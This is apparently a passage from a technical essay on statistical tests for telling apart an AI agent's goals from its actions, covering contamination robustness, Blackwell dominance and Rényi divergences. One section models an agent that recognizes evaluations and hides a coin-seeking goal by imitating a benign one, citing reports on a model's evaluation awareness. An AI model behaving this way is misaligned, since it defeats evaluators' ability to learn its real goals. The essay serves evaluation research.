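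| 1% random slips | 33 | 30 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| worst 1% | 35 | 38 | 0.081 | 0.070 |

At a contamination rate of 5%, the Chernoff information is 0.058 for FORK and 0.026 for TURN-BACK, so FORK is more than twice as good.

With enough contamination, agents with different goals could act identically, and no number of trials would tell them apart. The two sets of allowed distributions first overlap when η = TV/(1 + TV), where TV is the total variation between p and q. This threshold is 17% for TURN-BACK and 29% for FORK. Total variation therefore determines how much error in the predictions a test can tolerate, although it is a poor guide to how long tests perform when the predictions are exact.

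Some kinds of error harm TURN-BACK less. Sometimes the agent behaves as predicted but the tester loses a non-random subset of the runs, for instance because they crash or time out. The same 2026 paper also works out the least favorable pair for this case. Losing runs can make a common action look rarer, but it can't create turns back that never happened. If the tester loses up to about 1% of the runs, KL(p‖q) for TURN-BACK falls only from 2.26 to 2.16.

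Huber's method also changes how the tester weighs evidence, because it replaces the original ratios with those in the first table of this part. This matters most when testing can stop early. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) notes that in Wald's method a single ratio near zero or infinity can ruin the whole product. With limits of 99 to 1, a tester using Wald's method concludes that the agent seeks the coin at the first turn back. If right-end agents turn back 1% of the time, the tester misclassifies 19% of them within 21 trials, instead of the intended 1% or so. With the ratio capped at 19.8, one turn back isn't enough and the error guarantee holds again, but testing a coin-seeker takes about 13 trials on average instead of 5. In FORK the cap lowers the evidence per trial only from 0.85 to 0.81, and the tester still stops at a lead of six.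 *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) develops a robust method for tests with finitely many outcomes that adapts as results come in and has guarantees on how soon it stops.

Huber's recipe still needs starting predictions. *Robust Hypothesis Testing with Wasserstein Uncertainty Sets* (2021) points out that the recipe fails if the tester uses raw samples as the predictions, because the likelihood ratio is then zero or infinite for any outcome that only one sample contains. This is a serious problem when outcomes are so varied that two samples rarely share one. With two actions and 100 simulated runs, the zero in q does no harm because q* is still 0.01.

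The tester also has to choose η, because the cutoffs depend on it. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) points out this dependence and proposes a test that doesn't require the rate. *On the Sample Complexity of Robust Binary Hypothesis Testing* constructs tests with three outcomes where slightly overestimating η greatly increases the number of trials needed. Slightly underestimating it can be worse, because the probabilities of the two mistakes then add up to nearly 1 in a long test, which is no better than guessing. A tester who knows only a range for η should use its upper end.

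### Wrong predictions and repeated trials

More trials reduce the effect of chance but don't correct the predictions. Suppose an agent's actions really follow some distribution d. The average log-likelihood ratio per trial is then

KL(d‖q) − KL(d‖p)

and a long test names whichever goal has the prediction closer to d. If right-end agents turn back more than 1.8% of the time, their behavior is closer to the coin-seeker's 20% than to one in a million, as KL divergence measures it. They may do so by bouncing off the wall, for instance.

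If the true rate is 3%, a tester who still believes it is one in a million will wrongly name the coin goal for 26% of right-end agents after 10 trials, 81% after 100 and 99% after 1,000, while the reported odds grow more extreme. FORK has much more room for error, because a long test would go wrong only if a right-end agent took the upper path over half the time, instead of the predicted 30%. Capping the ratio at 19.8 raises the true rate above which a long TURN-BACK test goes wrong from 1.8% to 6.6%.

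Uncertainty about the predictions therefore limits how accurate a test can be, however long it is. If the tester thinks there is a 1 in 10 chance that the true rate is 3%, and the goals are equally likely, the overall error of this method can't fall below about 5%.

The log-likelihood ratio only compares the two predictions with each other, so a tester needs the action counts to see that both are wrong. In 1,000 trials, a coin-seeker should turn back about 200 times and a right-end agent almost never, so 30 turns back fit neither prediction. A tester who sees this should revise the predictions before concluding which goal the agent has.

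Nitinawarat and colleagues showed that a tester should repeat the test with the greatest Chernoff information, but their result assumes that the predictions are exact. When the predictions may be wrong, it is safer to divide the trials among several tests that depend on different assumptions, because one faulty assumption then affects only part of the evidence. Running one test in many layouts helps for the same reason, if the layouts affect the agent differently.

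### Agents that suspect a test

A language model may recognize that it is in a test and behave as its evaluators would like, whatever its goal. The predictions p and q describe an agent that doesn't notice the test, so the tester has to adjust them. Suppose a coin-seeker hides its goal in a share w of trials by acting exactly as a right-end agent would. Its actions then follow the distribution (1 − w)p + wq.

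| Share of trials in which the agent hides its goal | Chernoff information, FORK | Chernoff information, TURN-BACK |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.087 | 0.158 |
| 50% | 0.021 | 0.074 |
| 90% | 0.0009 | 0.013 |

Hiding lowers the score of FORK more than that of TURN-BACK. In FORK it narrows the gap between the two probabilities for the upper path, and the score shrinks roughly with the square of that gap. In TURN-BACK it makes turning back rarer without weakening it as evidence, so the score shrinks roughly in proportion to how often the agent turns back. When the agent hides 90% of the time, reaching a 1% error takes about 2,900 trials of FORK but 195 of TURN-BACK. Slips and hiding favor different tests, so a tester has to judge which is more likely.

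These figures assume that the agent decides separately in each trial whether to hide. If something in the test, such as an artificial setting, reveals that it is a test, the agent may hide every time. Both goals then predict the same actions, and every score is zero. A tester who doesn't know this will confidently draw the wrong conclusion. After 21 stays in TURN-BACK, the evidence for the right-end goal passes 99 to 1, even if the agent wants the coin.

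It is hard to say what w is for current models. In 96% of episodes in a pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). But a model can consider the possibility and still act as it otherwise would.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, separates evaluation awareness, the ability to recognize a test, from evaluation invariance, which means behaving the same way regardless. Anthropic's own audits looked inside the model for signs that awareness had shaped a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for the earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how far the choices changed, or in which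 direction. A tester needs both to work out p and q, because a model that hides a bad goal and one that becomes more cautious whatever its goal would shift the predictions in different ways.

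## When every score ranks two tests the same way

Random slips lower every score for both FORK and TURN-BACK. Slips are noise, and noise can't make two goals easier to tell apart. If one test is a noisy version of another, no divergence discussed so far can rank the noisy one higher, so the tester doesn't need to choose a score. Neither FORK nor TURN-BACK is a noisy version of the other. Repeating them doesn't settle which is better, because for any number of trials some testers should prefer FORK and others TURN-BACK.

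### Blackwell's ordering

The statistician David Blackwell turned this idea into an ordering of tests in 1951. Test A dominates test B if a tester could produce B's result by adding noise to A's result, without knowing the agent's goal. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* represents the noise as a table that gives, for each result of A, the probability of reporting each result of B. The table has to be the same under both goals.

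Suppose a faulty camera records the wrong path in one out of five FORK trials, at random. It records the upper path with probability 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 under the coin goal and 0.38 under the right-end goal. A tester with a good camera could reproduce these probabilities by flipping each recorded result with probability 0.2, so FORK with a good camera dominates FORK with the faulty one.

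| Score | FORK | FORK, faulty camera |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.400 | 0.240 |
| KL, either direction | 0.339 | 0.117 |
| Chernoff information | 0.087 | 0.030 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.084 | 0.029 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.082 | 0.029 |

Every score falls because noise averages likelihood ratios. When the faulty camera reports the upper path, the ratio is 0.62/0.38 = 1.63, a weighted average of the original 2.33 and 0.43. Total variation, Hellinger, Jensen–Shannon and both KL divergences are all averages, over the right-end agent's actions, of a convex function of the ratio (one whose graph never bends downward). For KL(p‖q) the function is r ln r. Averaging the ratios before applying a convex function never gives more than averaging afterward. For the reported upper path, averaging first gives 0.80 instead of 1.11. Similar reasoning shows that noise lowers c(s)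 for every s, and so lowers Chernoff information. The data processing inequality is the general rule that noise cannot raise these scores.

An agent that hides its goal in some trials has the same effect on the results as noise that replaces a share of the records with random draws from q.

By Blackwell's theorem, A dominates B exactly when every tester does at least as well with A as with B, whatever their prior and however bad they consider each kind of mistake. With two goals, this means that for any rule for judging B's result, some rule for judging A's result has no more misses and no more false alarms.

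### Why neither FORK nor TURN-BACK dominates

The table gives the lowest miss rate a tester can reach in one trial for a given cap on wrong announcements of the coin goal. To reach the cap exactly, the tester sometimes has to decide at random. With a cap of 5%, the tester announces the coin goal after one in six upper paths in FORK, or after every turn back and one in 20 stays in TURN-BACK.

| Cap on wrong announcements | Lowest miss rate, FORK | Lowest miss rate, TURN-BACK |
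|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.000 | 0.800 |
| 0.05 | 0.883 | 0.760 |
| 0.13 | 0.697 | 0.696 |
| 0.30 | 0.300 | 0.560 |
| 0.50 | 0.214 | 0.400 |

TURN-BACK is better for caps below about 13% and FORK is better for caps above it, so neither test dominates the other. The two KL rankings already implied this by disagreeing, since they would have agreed if one test dominated.

For tests with two actions, a quicker check is to compare the ranges of their likelihood ratios. If A dominates B, B's ratios must lie between A's lowest and highest, because noise averages likelihood ratios. When A has only two actions, the converse also holds, because mixing A's two ratios in the right proportions gives any ratio between them. FORK's ratios are 0.43 and 2.33, and TURN-BACK's are 0.80 and 200,000. Neither range contains the other, so neither test dominates the other.

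More trials don't change this, since the most extreme ratios after n trials are the nth powers of those after one. Staying ten times in TURN-BACK favors the right-end goal by only 9 to 1, while taking the lower path ten times in FORK favors it by about 4,800 to 1. A tester who begins at 100 to 1 for the coin goal will still favor it after any ten trials of TURN-BACK, but might favor the right-end goal after ten trials of FORK.

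### A fixed decision and many trials

That tester will eventually prefer TURN-BACK, though. Moscarini and Smith (2002), in *The Law of Large Demand for Information*, proved that if one test has higher Chernoff information than another, a tester with a given prior and payoffs prefers it once the number of trials is large enough. The theorem applies when the number of trials is fixed in advance and the decision has finitely many options. The tester's expected payoff after n trials falls short of the payoff from knowing the goal for certain by an amount that shrinks like the Bayes error, in proportion to exp(−nC)/√n. The prior and payoffs affect only the constant in front. Their exact formula excludes tests with evenly spaced log-likelihood ratios, which include every test with two actions, but the ranking still holds here because it depends only on the exponential rate.

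The number of trials after which the ranking holds depends on the decision. For a tester who counts both mistakes equally, this number varies with the prior as follows.

| Prior of the coin goal | TURN-BACK has the lower error from trial |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.99 | 29 |

With a prior of 0.99, FORK has the lower error from the 6th trial to the 28th. After 21 trials, its error is 0.3%, compared with 0.9% for TURN-BACK. The crossover can come arbitrarily late, because for any number of trials n, some priors favor the coin goal so strongly that n stays in TURN-BACK can't overturn them but n lower paths in FORK can. So a tester who must pick a test before knowing who will use the results, or for what, can't rely on Chernoff information alone.

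Moscarini and Smith also found that when the price per trial is low, a tester buys roughly ln(1/price)/C trials, and so buys fewer trials of the better test.

### Rényi divergences

To compare tests for every decision at once, the tester needs a whole family of scores. The Rényi divergence of order t, for any positive t other than 1, is

R_t(p‖q) = ln(Σ p(a)^t q(a)^(1−t)) / (t − 1)

The family includes several of the earlier scores, as van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, set out.

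- As t approaches 1, R_t becomes the KL divergence.
- Order ½ is −2 ln BC, twice the Bhattacharyya distance. It is the only order for which swapping p and q makes no difference.
- As t grows without limit, R_t approaches the logarithm of the highest likelihood ratio.
- For t between 0 and 1, (1 − t)R_t(p‖q) is the curve c(t) whose peak is the Chernoff information.

Rényi divergences add up over independent trials, never fall as the order rises, and obey the data processing inequality.

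| Order | FORK, either direction | TURN-BACK, R(p‖q) | TURN-BACK, R(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.174 | 0.222 | 0.222 |
| 1 | 0.339 | 2.26 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.566 | 10.6 | 0.223 |
| ∞ | 0.847 | 12.2 | 0.223 |

### Every decision at once

In *From Blackwell Dominance in Large Samples to Rényi Divergences and Back Again*, Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2021) characterized when one test is at least as good as another for every decision, given enough trials. Test A dominates test B in this sense exactly when A has the higher Rényi divergence at every positive order, in both directions. The number of trials needed is the same for every prior and every set of payoffs. The theorem assumes that no action has probability zero under only one of the goals, and that the two tests differ in both their highest and lowest likelihood ratios. They give an example with a tie in which the equivalence fails.

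For one test to be better than another when both are repeated many times, its Rényi divergences must be higher, because each one determines the best payoff in some decision problem. Higher divergences are also sufficient, because they control how fast the probabilities of unusually strong or misleading records shrink.

In the table above, FORK scores higher than TURN-BACK in one direction and lower in the other, so neither dominates however long the test. The theorem also gives the number of trials of one test needed to match one trial of the other for every decision, when tests are long. The lowest ratio of TURN-BACK's Rényi divergences to FORK's is 0.223/0.847 = 0.26, so matching one trial of FORK takes about 3.8 trials of TURN-BACK. The lowest ratio of FORK's divergences to TURN-BACK's is 0.052, at an order of about 1.6, so matching one trial of TURN-BACK takes about 19 trials of FORK.

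Even if neither of two tests dominates on one trial, one can dominate whenever both are repeated enough times. Azrieli (2014) showed this in *Comment on the Law of Large Demand for Information*, correcting Moscarini and Smith's claim that if neither test dominates on one trial, neither does after n trials. Dominance in all long tests is still a stricter requirement than having the higher Chernoff information.

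In one of his examples, the first test reveals the goal with certainty half the time and otherwise gives no evidence. The second is a fork in which the agent goes up with probability 0.9 under one goal and 0.1 under the other. On one trial the fork has the lower error, 0.1 against 0.25, and the higher total variation and Jensen–Shannon divergence. After n trials of each, the first test dominates whenever the fork's equal-prior error is at least ½ × 2⁻ⁿ. It dominates after eight trials and after any number from ten on, but not after nine, because this fork's error, like FORK's, falls only on odd-numbered trials.

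The dominant test here has three outcomes. A test with only two can't become dominant through repetition. To dominate after n trials, it must have the wider range of likelihood ratios, and a two-outcome test with the wider range already dominates on one trial.

### Two tests with two outcomes

Mu and colleagues use two tests to show why both directions matter. In the first, the agent goes left with probability 2/3 under the coin goal and 1/3 under the right-end goal. In the second, these probabilities are 8/9 and 2/3.

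| Score | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.333 | 0.222 |
| Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0.057 | 0.037 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.057 | 0.038 |
| Chernoff information | 0.059 | 0.039 |
| KL(p‖q) | 0.231 | 0.134 |
| KL(q‖p) | 0.231 | 0.174 |
| Rényi order 2, R(q‖p) | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| Rényi order 3, R(q‖p) | 0.506 | 0.608 |
| Rényi order ∞, R(q‖p) | 0.693 | 1.099 |

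All the scores from earlier parts favor the first test, but it doesn't dominate the second. The first test has a higher Rényi divergence R(p‖q) at every order but a lower R(q‖p) at every order above 2. This is because the second test's rarer action, going right, has probability 1/9 under the coin goal and 1/3 under the right-end goal. Going right therefore favors the right-end goal by 3 to 1, while no action in the first test favors either goal by more than 2 to 1.

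For a tester who gives the coin goal a prior of 0.7, one trial of the first test therefore leaves the error at 0.30, while one trial of the second reduces it to 0.278. After n trials, the strongest possible evidence for the right-end goal is 2ⁿ to 1 in the first test and 3ⁿ to 1 in the second, so the second test is always better for some prior. Agreement among the usual scores is necessary for dominance but doesn't prove it.

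The second test loses this advantage if the tester can stop early. *Ranking Experiments under Sequential Sampling* (Li and Liu, 2026) limits the average number of trials instead of fixing the number. If one test has the higher KL divergence in both directions, it is at least as good as the other for every decision once the budget is large enough. The first test meets this condition. With early stopping, the average evidence per trial matters more than the strongest possible record. FORK and TURN-BACK remain unranked even with early stopping, because each has the higher KL divergence in one direction.

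Li and Liu point out that all three criteria can be read from one curve, c(s) turned upside down and extended to s below 0 and above 1. In terms of c(s), the 2002 theorem compares the heights of the peaks, and the early-stopping rule compares the slopes at s = 0 and s = 1. The 2021 theorem requires one test's curve to lie above the other's everywhere between 0 and 1 and below it everywhere outside. The curves of FORK and TURN-BACK cross at about s = 0.36, so neither test meets this requirement.

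### Three or more goals

Mu and colleagues conjectured a similar theorem for more than two hypotheses, but it is false. *Blackwell Boundaries* (Liu, 2026) gives two tests with three hypotheses and two outcomes that meet all the conjectured conditions, yet the test that should dominate doesn't do so at any number of trials. *Matrix majorization in large samples* (Farooq, Fritz and colleagues, 2023) proves a variant that uses Rényi-like divergences among all the hypotheses at once and requires strict inequalities at certain limits.

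The 2023 theorem and the conjecture differ in what they require of the limits. One limit is the highest value, over all outcomes, of the squared probability under the first hypothesis divided by the product of the probabilities under the other two. It is 25/16 in both of Liu's tests, a tie that the conjecture allowed but the theorem excludes.

### Scores that add up over trials

The 2021 theorem also limits the choice of scores. Suppose a score adds up over independent trials, including trials of different tests, and never rises when someone adds noise. Mu and colleagues prove that any such score, if it is finite whenever the likelihood ratios are bounded, is a mixture of Rényi divergences, meaning a sum of Rényi divergences in either direction with nonnegative weights, or a limit of such sums.

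The first half of the proof starts with a test A whose Rényi divergences are all higher than test B's. For some n, n trials of A then dominate n trials of B, meaning that adding noise to A's results can reproduce B's. Since noise can't raise the score, n trials of A score at least as high as n trials of B. Scores add across independent trials, so one trial of A also scores at least as high as one trial of B. The second half shows that any additive score that respects this ranking must be a mixture of Rényi divergences.

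| Score | Mixture of Rényi divergences? |
|---|---|
| KL, either direction | yes, order 1 |
| Jeffreys divergence | yes, order 1 in both directions |
| Bhattacharyya distance, −ln BC | yes, half of order ½ |
| c(s) for a fixed s between 0 and 1 | yes, 1 − s times order s |
| Chernoff information | no, adds up only when one test is repeated |
| Total variation, Jensen–Shannon, squared Hellinger | no, don't add up |

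Chernoff information fails because the best s can differ between tests, as it does for FORK and TURN-BACK. The sum of the two KL divergences is the Jeffreys divergence, though Mu and colleagues call it "twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence".

The tester still has to choose the weights, and the choice matters most for rare actions. Each tenfold cut in the right-end agent's probability of turning back adds 2.30 to the order-2 divergence, five times as much as it adds to KL(p‖q). A mixture with weight on high orders therefore depends even more on that uncertain probability. Orders below 1 limit the effect because the divergence at any fixed order below 1 stays finite even when that probability is zero.
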